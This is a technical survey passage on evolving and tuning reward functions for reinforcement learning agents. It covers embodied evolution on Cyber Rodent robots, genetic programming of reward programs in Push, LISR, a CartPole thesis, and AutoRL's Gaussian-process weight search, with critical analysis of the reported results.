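Ackley and Littman's agents had only an inherited reward. Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, combined evolved rewards with fixed ones and ran the search on real robots. The robots, called Cyber Rodents, are 22 cm long and have two wheels, a camera, distance sensors and an infrared port. Three of them shared a 6 by 5 metre field with four obstacles and many battery packs for recharging.

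The fixed rewards, which Uchibe and Doya call extrinsic, concern three things: avoiding collisions, capturing battery packs and mating. Mating means that two robots exchange genomes by infrared. The evolved rewards, which they call intrinsic, depend on what the robot senses, such as the sight of a battery pack or another robot. The robot does not add the two kinds together. It looks for a policy that solves this problem:

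maximise the average intrinsic reward, provided that the average of each extrinsic reward stays above its threshold

The genome encodes the intrinsic reward. During its life, the robot learns a policy with a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the numbers in the policy to improve the averages. In this approach, called embodied evolution, the robots themselves carry out scoring, selection and reproduction during their lives. In an earlier version, Uchibe and Doya (2007) allowed a robot to mate only if it met some of the constraints. After a successful mating, the fitness values determined which of several genetic operations changed the reward.

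After about 130 minutes, all three robots had learned to forage well enough to keep running. Evolution had found intrinsic rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots, and these rewards led the robots to approach both. A designer could have guessed that such rewards would help, but the balance between several rewards is hard to guess and usually needs careful tuning. Without the constraints, a robot that maximised its intrinsic reward only wandered around the field, so the evolved reward did not describe the task by itself. With only three robots, the experiment shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how well.

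Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that Uchibe and Doya had explored only shaping rewards. This is loosely true, since the evolved rewards encourage useful steps towards a goal. Strictly, though, a shaping reward supplements the task reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. Uchibe and Doya's robots maximise the intrinsic reward itself, and the extrinsic rewards only limit which policies they may use, as Barto and colleagues point out. Changing the intrinsic reward can therefore change which of the permitted policies is best. Niekum wanted to evolve rewards that define a new and easier problem, and cared about the distinction because an agent can eventually "learn away" a shaping reward.

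### Shaping rewards evolved with the learner's settings

Another study from the same robot project fits Niekum's description exactly. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolved potential-based shaping rewards together with the settings of the learning algorithm. The genome contains the numbers that define the potential and those that control learning and exploration. During its life, the agent learns value estimates, much as a Q-learning agent does. An explicit genetic algorithm keeps the genomes that improve the agent's learning performance.

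One test was the mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. Elfwing reports that the best genome improved initial performance by a factor of more than 10 and sped up convergence to a robust policy by a factor of more than 60. These figures are for the best solution found, and they combine the effects of the shaping reward and better learning settings. The other test was a foraging task for a Cyber Rodent robot. The genomes evolved in simulation, and the best one was then transferred to a real robot, which learned about as well as the simulated one.

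The settings that evolved alongside the shaping rewards help to explain how those rewards work. The agents choose actions with a softmax rule, in which a temperature τ controls exploration. At a high temperature they choose almost at random, and at zero they always take the action with the highest estimated value. τ evolved towards zero very early. Another setting, λ, which controls how far back along its path the agent passes new information about reward, also became small. A good shaping reward gives useful feedback at every step, so the agent needs less exploration and has less need to pass information about a distant success back to earlier steps.

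This agrees with Wiewiora's proof that, for Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as better starting values. Evolution was in effect giving the agent an innate estimate of which states are good, as it did for Ackley and Littman's agents. An agent that has such an estimate and doesn't explore will learn quickly if the estimate is right, but it may take a long time to detect a change in the task.

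Barto and colleagues called the study by Elfwing and colleagues the closest to their own. Both studies score a reward by the performance of the agent that learns from it. The main difference is that Elfwing and colleagues searched only potential-based rewards, so they could not have found a reward like the punishment for eating fish in Sorg's experiment.

### Survival or a ranking as the judge

Elfwing and colleagues had to define good performance before they could rank anything. Elfwing notes that no general principles exist for writing a fitness function and that designers often find one by trial and error. An explicit ranking can therefore move the trial and error from the reward function to the fitness function, although the fitness function is usually easier to write because it does not have to guide learning.

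The designer of a simulated world where survivors reproduce doesn't have to write a fitness function, but the settings they choose for that world still determine which inherited rewards spread. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo decided that a plant supplies up to 100 units of energy, that a move uses 0.3, and that reproduction requires 60 units and uses 50. If plants were so common that any agent could stumble on them, for example, there would be little selection for a reward that leads agents to food.

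Selection by survival also gives the designer less control over the search. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) note that if agents reproduce when they choose and die when they run out of energy, births and deaths are independent, so the population can grow or shrink, whereas a ranking normally fills a fixed number of places in every generation. They add that the agents partly control their own evolution and may evolve to reproduce intensively or hardly at all, whatever the designer intended.

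Elfwing's dissertation contains two direct comparisons, both in simulations of the Cyber Rodent. Each robot hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it, so that a few robots could support a large enough population. In the earlier comparison, the genome determined how an agent switched between ready-made behaviours but did not include a reward. Fitness was the number of battery packs captured. When a central program ranked all the agents by fitness, they captured more packs than agents that picked their own partners. The latter mated more often, because frequent mating spread their genomes.

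In the later comparison, *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya did evolve rewards. The genome encoded shaping rewards for foraging and mating, the learning settings and a small network that switched between the two behaviours. The agents never calculated or exchanged a fitness score. An agent could reproduce only by mating with an agent in another robot, and its chance of leaving offspring depended on its current energy. Across 20 simulated runs, this method worked about as well as a central ranking and started from a higher level of performance. Selection by survival and mating can therefore match a ranking, at least when the designer's aim is survival and mating. For a task such as landing a spacecraft, the designer would first have to build a world in which good landings lead to more offspring.

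Later simulations suggest that selection for survival doesn't determine every number in a reward. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents that are born, eat and die evolve one reward for food and another for moving. The reward for normal food evolved reliably. The reward for moving ended up either strongly positive or slightly negative, even though a positive reward for moving can make an agent waste energy. When the world also contained poor and poisonous food, the rewards for the less important foods were unstable. This is probably because selection acts only weakly on numbers that make little difference to survival, an effect similar to the shielding that Ackley and Littman observed. The best reward may also keep changing in a world with many agents. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) explores this possibility with a simulation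 in which what an agent must do to survive depends on how the others evolve.

### Following the slope instead

Dabney and Barto criticized the evolutionary algorithms used in all this work as uninformed, because the algorithms change the numbers at random and rely on selection to keep the improvements. They listed as examples the experiments of Ackley and Littman, Uchibe and Doya, and Elfwing and colleagues, along with work by Schembri and colleagues (2007) and Snel and Hayes (2008).

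Dabney and Barto's alternative calculates how fitness would change if each reward number were slightly higher. A reward affects the agent's value estimates, which affect its choices and therefore its fitness. They recorded one agent's lifetime and worked backwards through it, applying the chain rule of calculus at every step. They then moved all the reward numbers a little in the direction that raised fitness and started another lifetime.

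In the Hungry-Thirsty task, this took just over 100 rounds, whereas the exhaustive search tested 3,240 candidates. The resulting reward function did almost as well as the best one from the exhaustive search. Dabney and Barto reported a running time of minutes instead of hours. They judged their method much faster than genetic algorithms but did not run one for comparison.

If an agent never eats during its life, however, its fitness is zero and the calculation gives no direction for changing the reward numbers. When this happened in the harder layouts, Dabney and Barto changed the numbers by small random amounts until an agent found food. Unlike an evolutionary algorithm, the method also requires a fitness function with a known formula and a learner whose every update can be traced.

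## Evolving rewards as programs

The evolutionary searches described so far could change only the numbers in a reward whose form the designer had fixed. Dabney and Barto's gradient calculation has the same limit. Genetic programming instead makes each candidate a small program that takes the agent's observations as input and returns a reward. Mutation and crossover can then change the formula as well as the numbers in it.

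*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes the two roles of a program in such a search. The algorithm cuts up and rearranges programs as data to make new candidates, and the computer runs each candidate to score it. Many systems store a program as a tree. For the reward 0.5 − 0.51 × hungry, the top of the tree is an addition. One of its branches is the constant 0.5, and the other is a multiplication with its own branches for hungry and −0.51. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a new random one, and crossover swaps branches between two parents. Because branches differ in size, programs can grow from one generation to the next. They often collect parts that don't affect the result, a problem called bloat, so designers usually limit program size.

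### A reward program on the stack

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) used Push, a language designed to make programs easy to evolve, as Spector explains in *Genetic Programming with Push*. A Push program is a sequence of values and instructions that the computer runs from left to right. The computer puts values on a stack, a list it can access only at the top. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts its result back there.

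Push has a separate stack for each type of data, such as whole numbers, decimal numbers and true-or-false values. For example, the instruction INTEGER.= takes two whole numbers from one stack and puts true or false on another. If a stack holds too few values for an instruction, the instruction does nothing. A Push program still runs after almost any random change, whereas such a change would often stop a program in an ordinary language from running.

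The following programs are invented and use only decimal numbers. The reward above becomes:

`0.5 hungry −0.51 × +`

Here hungry stands for 1 if the agent is hungry and 0 if it is not. For a hungry agent, the program runs like this:

| Item | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hungry | 0.5, 1 |
| −0.51 | 0.5, 1, −0.51 |
| × | 0.5, −0.51 |
| + | −0.01 |

The reward is the number left on the stack, −0.01. If the agent is not hungry, the same steps give 0.5, and thirst does not affect the reward in either case.

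Suppose mutation replaces the first item with another plus sign, which gives `+ hungry −0.51 × +`. The first plus does nothing because the stack is empty, and the last does nothing because the stack holds only one number. The reward is now −0.51 for a hungry agent and 0 otherwise. Both values are 0.5 lower than before, so the best policy stays the same.

Another mutation could replace −0.51 with thirsty, producing the program `0.5 hungry thirsty × +`. This program gives 1.5 when the agent is both hungry and thirsty and 0.5 otherwise. Multiplying two inputs that are each 0 or 1 works as a logical "and", so a single change has created a new condition. Selection would probably remove this program, because it gives the agent the highest reward for being both hungry and thirsty.

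For crossover, take a second parent, `y −0.2 × thirsty −0.04 × +`, where y is the agent's row. It penalises higher rows, which is of no use, but it also penalises thirst by 0.04. Crossover could add its last four items to the end of the original program:

`0.5 hungry −0.51 × + thirsty −0.04 × +`

A hungry agent now gets −0.05 if it is thirsty and −0.01 if it is not, the same values as the best reward from 2009. The child is longer than either parent. With a fixed-length list, the designer would have had to include a number for thirst from the start.

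### Evolved programs in the Hungry-Thirsty grid

Niekum and colleagues evolved reward programs for the Hungry-Thirsty task, in which food and water occupy corners of a grid. There are 12 possible arrangements, and a program's score depended on how well its Q-learning agents performed across different ones. William Langdon, who maintains a genetic programming bibliography, notes that the agent received the program's output in addition to its usual reward.

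In a short paper on early results, Niekum compared two versions of this search with the exhaustive search of 2009. In the first version, the programs could read only hunger and thirst. Agents with the best evolved program achieved higher fitness than agents with the best reward from 2009. Niekum attributed this to evolution not being confined to a grid of values, which let it find finer ones. The richer language cannot explain the improvement, because with two on-or-off inputs every program is equivalent to four numbers, one for each combination of inputs, and the exhaustive search had varied those same four numbers.

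In the second version, the programs could also read the agent's x and y position. There are 36 squares and four combinations of hunger and thirst, so a program could give a different reward in each of 144 situations. An exhaustive search with ten possible values for each situation would have to test 10¹⁴⁴ candidates. The evolutionary search with four variables did worse than the one with two until about the tenth generation, then overtook it and ended with a slightly better reward. Position presumably helps because the walls and corners are in the same places in every arrangement, so a reward could, for example, encourage the agent to visit corners.

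Niekum then gave the programs uninformative inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Adding two or four of them slowed the search relatively little. This result comes from curves of the best score found so far, which can never fall and which lucky scores push up. The curves are therefore better evidence that evolution can cope with useless inputs than of how much those inputs slow it.

In their longer article, Niekum and colleagues suggest that searching for a reward might be especially useful when environments differ from one another, when they change over time, or when lifetimes are short. According to Langdon's notes, the improvement in the unchanging task was statistically significant but seemed slight. It was larger when the environment changed or the agent's life was short. This fits Sorg's fishing experiment, in which the best reward depended on how long the agent had left to benefit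 from what it learned. An agent with a long life in a stable environment can partly make up for a poor reward by learning for longer.

Evolution could set the form of the reward, its constants and any conditions that combined several inputs. People still chose the variables a program could read, the instructions it could use, the fitness measure and the learner. Niekum used Push partly because it can express every computable function. But Langdon points out that the programs worked only with decimal numbers, which made the search much like ordinary genetic programming with trees.

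Niekum took the test with useless inputs as a sign that the method might work well on larger problems with many variables. In a later short paper, Niekum, Spector and Barto wrote that the method had promise for "highly successful adaptive technologies", but they referred readers to their earlier report for experimental results.

There is little evidence for this hope. Random numbers are probably the easiest kind of useless input to reject, because a program that relies on them gives a reward that fluctuates for no reason, and its agents learn badly. A robot's sensor readings are harder to sort out, since many of them correlate with success without contributing to it. The extra inputs also enlarged the space that evolution had to search but, as far as the published descriptions indicate, did not make the agent's own task harder. On a larger problem, the agent's task is harder to learn too,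 and each score takes longer to obtain. If no agent in the first generation achieves anything, selection also has no basis for preferring one program over another, whereas in a 6 by 6 grid even an agent that moves at random sometimes finds food.

### Symbolic rewards for neural-network agents

Ten years later, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, evolved reward programs for much harder tasks and for agents controlled by neural networks. They believed they were the first to use symbolic regression, a search for formulas, to find reward functions, although Niekum and colleagues had already done something very similar. Their programs are trees with at most three layers of operations, which include arithmetic, sine, cosine and tangent, maximum and minimum, a test for equality, and a gate that passes on one of two values depending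 on the sign of a third.

The method, called LISR, divides a population of 50 into two groups. In the first group, each member has a tree and a neural network that learns from the tree's rewards. The networks in the second group don't learn from rewards. Evolution changes their weights directly and keeps the networks that score well. Both groups record their experience in a shared memory. A member of the first group can learn from any step in this memory, including other members' steps, because its own tree can calculate a reward for it. LISR uses the environment's rewards only to measure fitness, as a total at the end of each episode.

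Sheikh and colleagues compared LISR with evolved networks alone, symbolic rewards alone, and an agent called Curiosity, which receives an extra reward from a neural network in addition to the environment's step-by-step rewards. The first four tasks came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and each method trained for 150 million frames with five random seeds. In HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, where a simulated body must learn to move forward, LISR did much better than evolved networks alone. In Swimmer, both found the best solution quickly, but evolved networks alone were slightly faster. Symbolic rewards alone did badly in MuJoCo, though slightly better than Curiosity in three of the four tasks.

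LISR's win over Curiosity in these tasks means little. The Curiosity agent used SAC, a strong learning algorithm for this kind of task, and also received the ordinary rewards, yet it failed to learn an effective policy in any of the tasks. Sheikh and colleagues say that LISR needs more experience than established methods such as SAC. The extra reward or its settings may therefore have held Curiosity back.

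Symbolic rewards were more successful in tasks with a small set of possible actions. Sheikh and colleagues tested them on the Atari game Amidar, LunarLander, and two simpler games, PixelCopter and Catcher. LISR did best overall, but in Catcher it only matched Curiosity. In PixelCopter and Catcher, symbolic rewards alone were enough to reach maximum performance.

The last tests, on scenes from a football simulator, compared LISR with evolved networks alone and with IMPALA, a method that learned from the simulator's step-by-step rewards. When the goal was empty, all three found good solutions in under five million steps, so evolved rewards were unnecessary. When three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper, IMPALA did better than LISR, though LISR came fairly close without the step-by-step rewards.

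Adding the first group improved on evolved networks alone, but this doesn't show that evolution found good rewards. The group also added networks that learn by a different method, which might have helped with other rewards too. A comparison with random trees would have tested this.

The only evolved reward that Sheikh and colleagues print in full makes this doubt more serious. It is for PixelCopter, in which a helicopter has to avoid the floor, the ceiling and a series of blocks. The program uses 22 operations, including a cosine of the distance to the ceiling and a tangent. Its last line returns the smaller of two numbers:

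reward = min(a / 10, z)

Here a is the number of the agent's action, and z is 1 if two intermediate results are exactly equal and 0 otherwise. The first result is the negative of an absolute value, so it is never above zero. The second is either a square or a number of at least 0.1, so it is never below zero. They can be equal only if both are zero, which requires a to be 0. If a is 0, the reward is min(0, z) = 0. If a is 1, z must be 0, so the reward is min(0.1, 0) = 0.

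If the game numbers its two actions 0 and 1, as is usual, the reward is always zero. With any other numbering, the reward would depend only on the action. The trigonometry never affects the result, so the program is an extreme case of bloat.

An agent can't learn to fly from a reward that is always zero. The tree may have survived because the published algorithm has no step that resets a network when its tree changes. A network that had learned from better trees, or from a useful sequence of them, could then keep scoring well with a useless one. This resembles Ackley and Littman's shielding, in which good inherited behaviour protected bad evaluation networks from selection. Training a new network for each tree would avoid the problem but take much more computation.

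Sheikh and colleagues claimed only that this reward was easier to analyse than the 5,634 parameters of Curiosity's reward networks, not that it was interpretable. They were right that it was easier, since a reader can find the fault with pencil and paper.

### Shaping rewards for balancing a pole

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, Gulčíková (2025) compared evolved programs with random ones on CartPole, a task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The plain reward is 1 for every step. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart goes too far to one side, or after 500 steps. Because the reward is the same at every step, it doesn't indicate when the pole is about to fall.

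The programs were trees with up to 17 levels. They could combine the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and angular speed, and constants, using arithmetic and powers. The agent received the program's output in addition to the plain reward. Gulčíková did not restrict the programs to potential-based shaping, so they could in principle change which policy was best.

To score a program, she trained an agent with it for 100,000 steps and measured how long the agent kept the pole up over all of its training. She subtracted penalties for programs whose output left the range from 0 to 1 or hardly varied. She arrived at this measure after several attempts. The first versions were based mainly on final performance and did not account for catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent learns the task and later loses the skill. Some of the trial and error had thus moved from designing the reward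 to designing the fitness measure, as Elfwing's remarks on fitness functions would suggest.

Each run of the search tested 7,500 programs. A population of 500 over 15 generations gave better results than 300 over 25 or 250 over 30. Choosing each parent from two random candidates worked much worse than choosing it from five or seven.

Gulčíková compared the evolved reward with the plain reward, with the best of 75,000 random programs and with a formula she had written by hand:

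1 − (|θ / 0.2095| + |x / 2.4|) / 2

Here θ is the angle of the pole in radians and x is the position of the cart. The formula gives 1 when the pole is upright and the cart is in the middle, and 0 when both are at their limits.

With PPO, the evolved reward worked best. The agent learned the task within 20,000 steps, about 15 times faster than with the plain reward, and then kept its performance. The simple handwritten reward also made learning faster and more stable. The best program from a random search led to fast learning at first, but the agent's performance sometimes collapsed later. With DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, all three added rewards helped by about the same amount.

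Evolution's advantage with PPO may also be partly due to a larger budget. Gulčíková meant to give both searches the same number of tests, and the other search's 75,000 tests equal ten evolutionary runs of 7,500. But she also writes that she increased the number of runs to 20 for the final search, which would have given evolution twice as many tests. She bases her conclusions on smoothed learning curves, without a statistical test of the differences. Even a single run of the evolutionary search used 750 million environment steps to find a reward that saves about 280,000 steps each time an agent learns the task.

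The evolved reward in her later tests is short enough to analyse:

θ × (θ − ω − ω) = θ² − 2θω

Here ω is the speed at which the pole turns. If the pole leans to the right by 0.1 and is swinging back at a speed of 0.5, the agent gets a reward of 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. If it is falling further at the same speed, the agent gets 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09. Unlike the plain reward, this one immediately reflects whether the pole is recovering or falling.

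The formula is also very close to potential-based shaping, although nothing in the search required this. Take the potential Φ = −50θ², which is highest when the pole is upright. CartPole advances by 0.02 seconds per step, so the next angle is about θ + 0.02ω. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is then

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ≈ 0.5θ² − 2θω

This differs from the evolved reward by only 0.5θ², which is at most about 0.02 before the pole tilts too far. The evolved reward does almost nothing except guide the agent toward the original goal, although the search could have produced a reward that changed that goal.

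Niekum had hoped that evolved rewards would capture what related tasks have in common and so help agents transfer what they learn. Gulčíková tested part of this idea by using the same evolved reward in seven altered versions of CartPole. She halved or doubled the pole's length, halved or doubled gravity, made the pole heavier or lighter, or doubled the cart's mass. In each version, a PPO agent learned from scratch with unchanged settings.

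Agents with the evolved reward learned the task reliably in every version. Agents with the plain reward failed completely when the pole was short or gravity was weak. They learned when gravity was strong or the pole was light, but the evolved reward made learning 20 to 30 times faster. These tests didn't include the handwritten formula, which might have worked just as well.

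## Searching the weights of a hand-written reward

Genetic programming can change the form of a reward, but designers of robot tasks often have a form in mind already. They want to reward progress and penalise collisions or wasted effort, and the hard part is deciding how much each should count. AutoRL, a method developed by robotics researchers at Google, automates only that decision. The designer writes a list of reward terms, and the reward is their weighted sum:

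reward = w₁ × term₁ + w₂ × term₂ + …

In a reward template, the terms of the reward stay fixed and the search sets only their weights. AutoRL treats these weights like a learning rate or any other setting, so a general-purpose tuning program can choose them.

### An office robot

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to find its way around offices. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles in front of the robot and to its sides, and a neural network turns these readings into a forward speed and a turning speed. In the point-to-point task, the robot has to reach a goal that may be around a corner. The fitness measure is 1 if it gets close enough to the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The reward has six terms, shown here with the weights that the search found:

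| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Step | always 1 | −0.446 |
| Goal distance | minus the distance to the goal | 0.333 |
| Collision | 1 if the robot hits something | −0.120 |
| Turning | minus the turning speed | 0.153 |
| Clearance | distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.671 |
| Goal | 1 if the robot is at the goal | 16.081 |

In the path-following task, the robot follows a line of waypoints, and its fitness is the share it reaches. The reward has four terms: a constant for each step, the distance to the next waypoint, a term for collisions and a term for coming too close to an obstacle.

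The search has two stages, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. In the first stage, all agents have neural networks of the same size but learn from different reward weights, and the search keeps the weights whose agent achieved the highest fitness. In the second stage, the reward weights stay fixed and the search varies the network's layer sizes. This stage scores each agent by the total reward it collects instead of its fitness, so any flaw in the chosen reward also affects the choice of network.

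In the small training environment, the final point-to-point agent had a fitness of 0.90, against 0.54 for an agent with hand-tuned settings. For path following, the figures were 0.56 and 0.26. Chiang and colleagues then tested the agents in three new, much larger buildings. The path-following agent succeeded in 98.7% of runs and the hand-tuned one in 88.3%. In the point-to-point task, the gap was only 2.5 percentage points, with 89% against 86.5%. If each agent made 100 runs in each building, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

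In their abstract, Chiang and colleagues report that the point-to-point agent was 26% more successful than comparison methods. That figure comes from a comparison with the dynamic window approach, a conventional planning method that doesn't learn, so it isn't the gain from searching for a reward. The hand-tuned agent kept switching between driving forwards and backwards, which made its paths longer and was risky because the scanner doesn't cover the area behind the robot. The AutoRL agent drove smoothly forwards, and on a real robot it followed an 80-metre path three times without a collision.

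Two features of the experiment make it hard to tell how much the reward weights contributed. First, the search chose the final agents' networks as well as their rewards. The best path-following agent from the first stage still showed signs of forgetting what it had learned, and this stopped only after the search had also chosen the network. Second, in the path-following task, the search could change how close the robot had to come to a waypoint to reach it. The fitness measure also includes this distance, so if the scoring used the searched value, the search could raise an agent's fitness by making the test easier.

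In the point-to-point task, the penalty for a collision is surprisingly small, equal to the penalty for being 36 cm farther from the goal for one step. The robot probably avoids obstacles because the clearance term gives it more reward for every centimetre of free space. In the path-following task, which uses the same robot, the collision weight is −34.158, about 100 times as large relative to the distance weight as in the point-to-point task. A designer therefore could not simply have copied good weights from one task to the other.

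### Four simulated bodies

Chiang and colleagues used CMA-ES to choose the weights, so their search was evolutionary in the strict sense. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, replaced CMA-ES with a different method and tested AutoRL on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In three of them, a body has to move forward. Ant has four legs, Walker has two legs and moves in a plane, and Humanoid has a torso, arms and legs. In the fourth, Humanoid Standup, the humanoid has to stand up from the ground.

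These tasks come with standard rewards that people wrote and tuned by hand. Faust and colleagues kept the terms and searched for new weights. Ant, Humanoid and Humanoid Standup have four terms:

- achievement, which is forward speed or, in Humanoid Standup, height
- a cost for effort
- a cost for impacts
- a survival bonus for every step

Walker has no impact term, so its search involved only three numbers.

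The current documentation for one of these tasks, the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, shows why the weights matter. At each step, the standard reward gives 5 if the humanoid is upright and 1.25 for every metre per second of forward speed, minus small penalties. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the humanoid falls. Ignoring the penalties, an agent that stands still for the whole episode earns 5,000. An agent that runs at 4 metres per second and falls halfway through earns the same. The survival bonus helps the agent learn not to fall, but it also rewards standing still.

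The search for new weights works as follows:

1. Draw 100 sets of weights at random and give one to each of 100 parallel workers. Each worker trains a new agent with its weights.
2. When an agent has finished training, let it act for 50 episodes and average its fitness.
3. Add the weights and the fitness to a shared record.
4. Use the whole record to choose the next set of weights, and start training another agent on the free worker.
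5. Stop after at most 1,000 agents and return the policy with the highest fitness.

Faust and colleagues ran this search with two learners, SAC and PPO, and two kinds of fitness measure. One was a simple measure of the task, either distance travelled or height. The other was the standard return, which is the total the agent would have earned from the standard reward.

The 2019 paper describes AutoRL as an evolutionary layer that trains a population of agents, but a Gaussian process bandit chooses the weights in step 4, so the method has no mutation or crossover. Like an evolutionary search, it has inner and outer loops and needs a lot of computation because each candidate set of weights requires its own training run.

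### How the bandit chooses

The bandit keeps a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how fitness depends on the weights, which assumes that similar weights lead to similar fitness. For untried weights, it gives a predicted fitness, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Near a finished trial, the prediction is close to that trial's result and σ is small, but far from all trials, the prediction returns to the average and σ is large.

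Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, whose work Faust and colleagues cite for this step, explain why neither number is enough. A search that always picks the highest μ tends to get stuck near the first good result. A search that always picks the highest σ explores everything, including regions that are clearly bad. Their rule adds the two:

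next weights = arg max over x of [ μ(x) + √β × σ(x) ]

Here x is a possible set of weights and β controls how strongly uncertainty counts. The sum is an optimistic estimate of the fitness at x, and the bandit tries the weights with the highest estimate.

An invented example with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose two agents have finished. A survival weight of 0.1 gave a fitness of 1.0 and a weight of 0.5 gave −0.5, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose also that the model assumes a correlation of exp(−d²/0.045) between the results of two weights that differ by d, and that there is no noise. With √β = 1.8, four possible choices for the next trial compare like this:

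| Survival weight | Predicted fitness μ | Uncertainty σ | μ + 1.8σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.85 |
| 0.45 | −0.43 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.78 |

The bandit picks 0.25. Its predicted fitness is lower than that of 0.15, but the prediction is less certain, so the actual fitness might be much higher. With √β = 0, the bandit would pick 0.15, and with √β = 3 it would pick 0.90, where the model has almost no information. After the new agent has finished, the bandit updates the model and repeats the calculation.

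The bandit uses the results of every trial, including those of poor candidates, which an evolutionary algorithm usually doesn't use once it has discarded them. This makes the bandit a sensible choice when each result requires a full training run and there are only three or four numbers to set. Srinivas and colleagues also proved that, with suitable values of β, the average gap between the bandit's choices and the best possible choice very probably shrinks towards zero as trials accumulate. The proof assumes that the unknown function is smooth, but fitness may not be, because a slightly larger survival bonus could make an agent stand still instead of walking.

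It is uncertain which rule AutoRL used. The search ran on Vizier, Google's internal tuning service. Golovin, Solnik and colleagues (2017) write in *Google Vizier* that, for fewer than 1,000 trials, the service by default used a Gaussian process bandit with a different rule, expected improvement. This rule picks the point with the largest expected gain over the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. It also balances prediction and uncertainty, so the two rules often lead to similar choices.

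*The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Vizier's default was by then the optimistic rule with √β = 1.8. It found that with such a large value, the bandit would use many of its early trials on the corners of the search space, where the model is most uncertain because they are farthest from other trials. Four weights between 0 and 1 have 16 corners, at which every weight is either 0 or 1. Vizier therefore at first allows only points close to earlier trials and gradually relaxes this limit. The 2024 version does contain an evolutionary-style algorithm, in which a pool of points moves towards the better ones, but it is used only to find the maximum of μ + 1.8σ, which requires no training of agents.

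### Gains over two baselines

Faust and colleagues compared AutoRL, which tuned only the reward and kept the learner's default settings, with two baselines. One used the default settings, and the other used Vizier to tune settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor. The comparison with Vizier is more informative because both searches had the same training budget and kept the best of many agents. The best of 1,000 agents will usually beat an agent with default settings through luck alone.

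With SAC, AutoRL beat the learner's tuned settings on all four tasks. The gains were fairly small on the simpler tasks, but on Humanoid, with distance as the fitness measure, the agent travelled almost six times as far (a 489% improvement). With PPO, AutoRL beat the tuned settings on Walker and Humanoid but not on Ant or Humanoid Standup, where both methods still did better than the default settings. The pattern was the same when the standard return was the fitness measure.

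The 489% figure probably depends a lot on the baseline, which tuned the learner's settings but presumably kept the standard reward, with its large bonus for staying upright. The score depended only on distance, and only AutoRL could reduce that bonus.

The sixfold gain may also be specific to the default settings that AutoRL kept, because Dierkes and colleagues found in LunarLander that reward weights and learner settings depend on each other. A gain of that size therefore cannot be assumed elsewhere.

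The weights that the searches found for Humanoid also suggest that a large survival bonus is a handicap:

| Term | SAC, distance | SAC, standard return | PPO, distance | PPO, standard return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.194 | 0.406 |
| Effort | 0.991 | 0.550 | 0.491 | 0.324 |
| Impact | 0.340 | 0.319 | 0.844 | 0.352 |
| Survival | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.080 |

In all four searches, the winning reward weighted forward speed 4 to 32 times as heavily as survival. The largest ratio came from a search that used the standard return as its fitness measure, even though survival counts heavily in that return. As with Sorg's bird, the best reward to learn from differed from the measure that the designer wanted to maximise. Presumably an agent with a small survival bonus has more reason to start walking, and an agent that walks well also stays upright.

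Other weights are harder to interpret. In Humanoid Standup, the winning weights on the survival bonus were 0.86 and 0.97 with SAC and 0.50 and 0.02 with PPO. They probably vary this much because the weight hardly matters in this task. According to *Humanoid Standup*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for the current version, the bonus is the same at every step and an episode never ends early. Every policy therefore receives the same total bonus, so its size cannot change which policy is best.

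Faust and colleagues also checked whether a simple fitness measure is good enough. They scored the agents selected for distance or height by the standard return, and the agents selected for the standard return by distance or height. On Humanoid, selecting for distance produced the agents that travelled farthest. On the other tasks, selecting for distance or height worked about as well as selecting for the standard return. A designer could therefore have used the simple measure instead of balancing the reward terms by hand, though someone would still have had to choose the terms.

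### Yes-or-no and graded fitness measures

For Humanoid Standup, the most direct fitness measure would be whether the agent stands up, with its torso at a height of about 1.4 metres. Faust and colleagues explain that they did not use it because it gives no credit for useful steps towards standing. Few of their agents ever reached that height, and many got stuck at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise onto one knee. A yes-or-no measure would give all of these stuck agents a score of 0, the same as an agent that never gets off the floor.

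The outer loop then has the same problem as an agent that is rewarded only for success. If the first 100 agents all score 0, the model predicts the same fitness for all weights, and only its uncertainty varies. The bandit therefore spreads its trials across the search space without favouring the weights that taught an agent to kneel, and an evolutionary algorithm would do no better.

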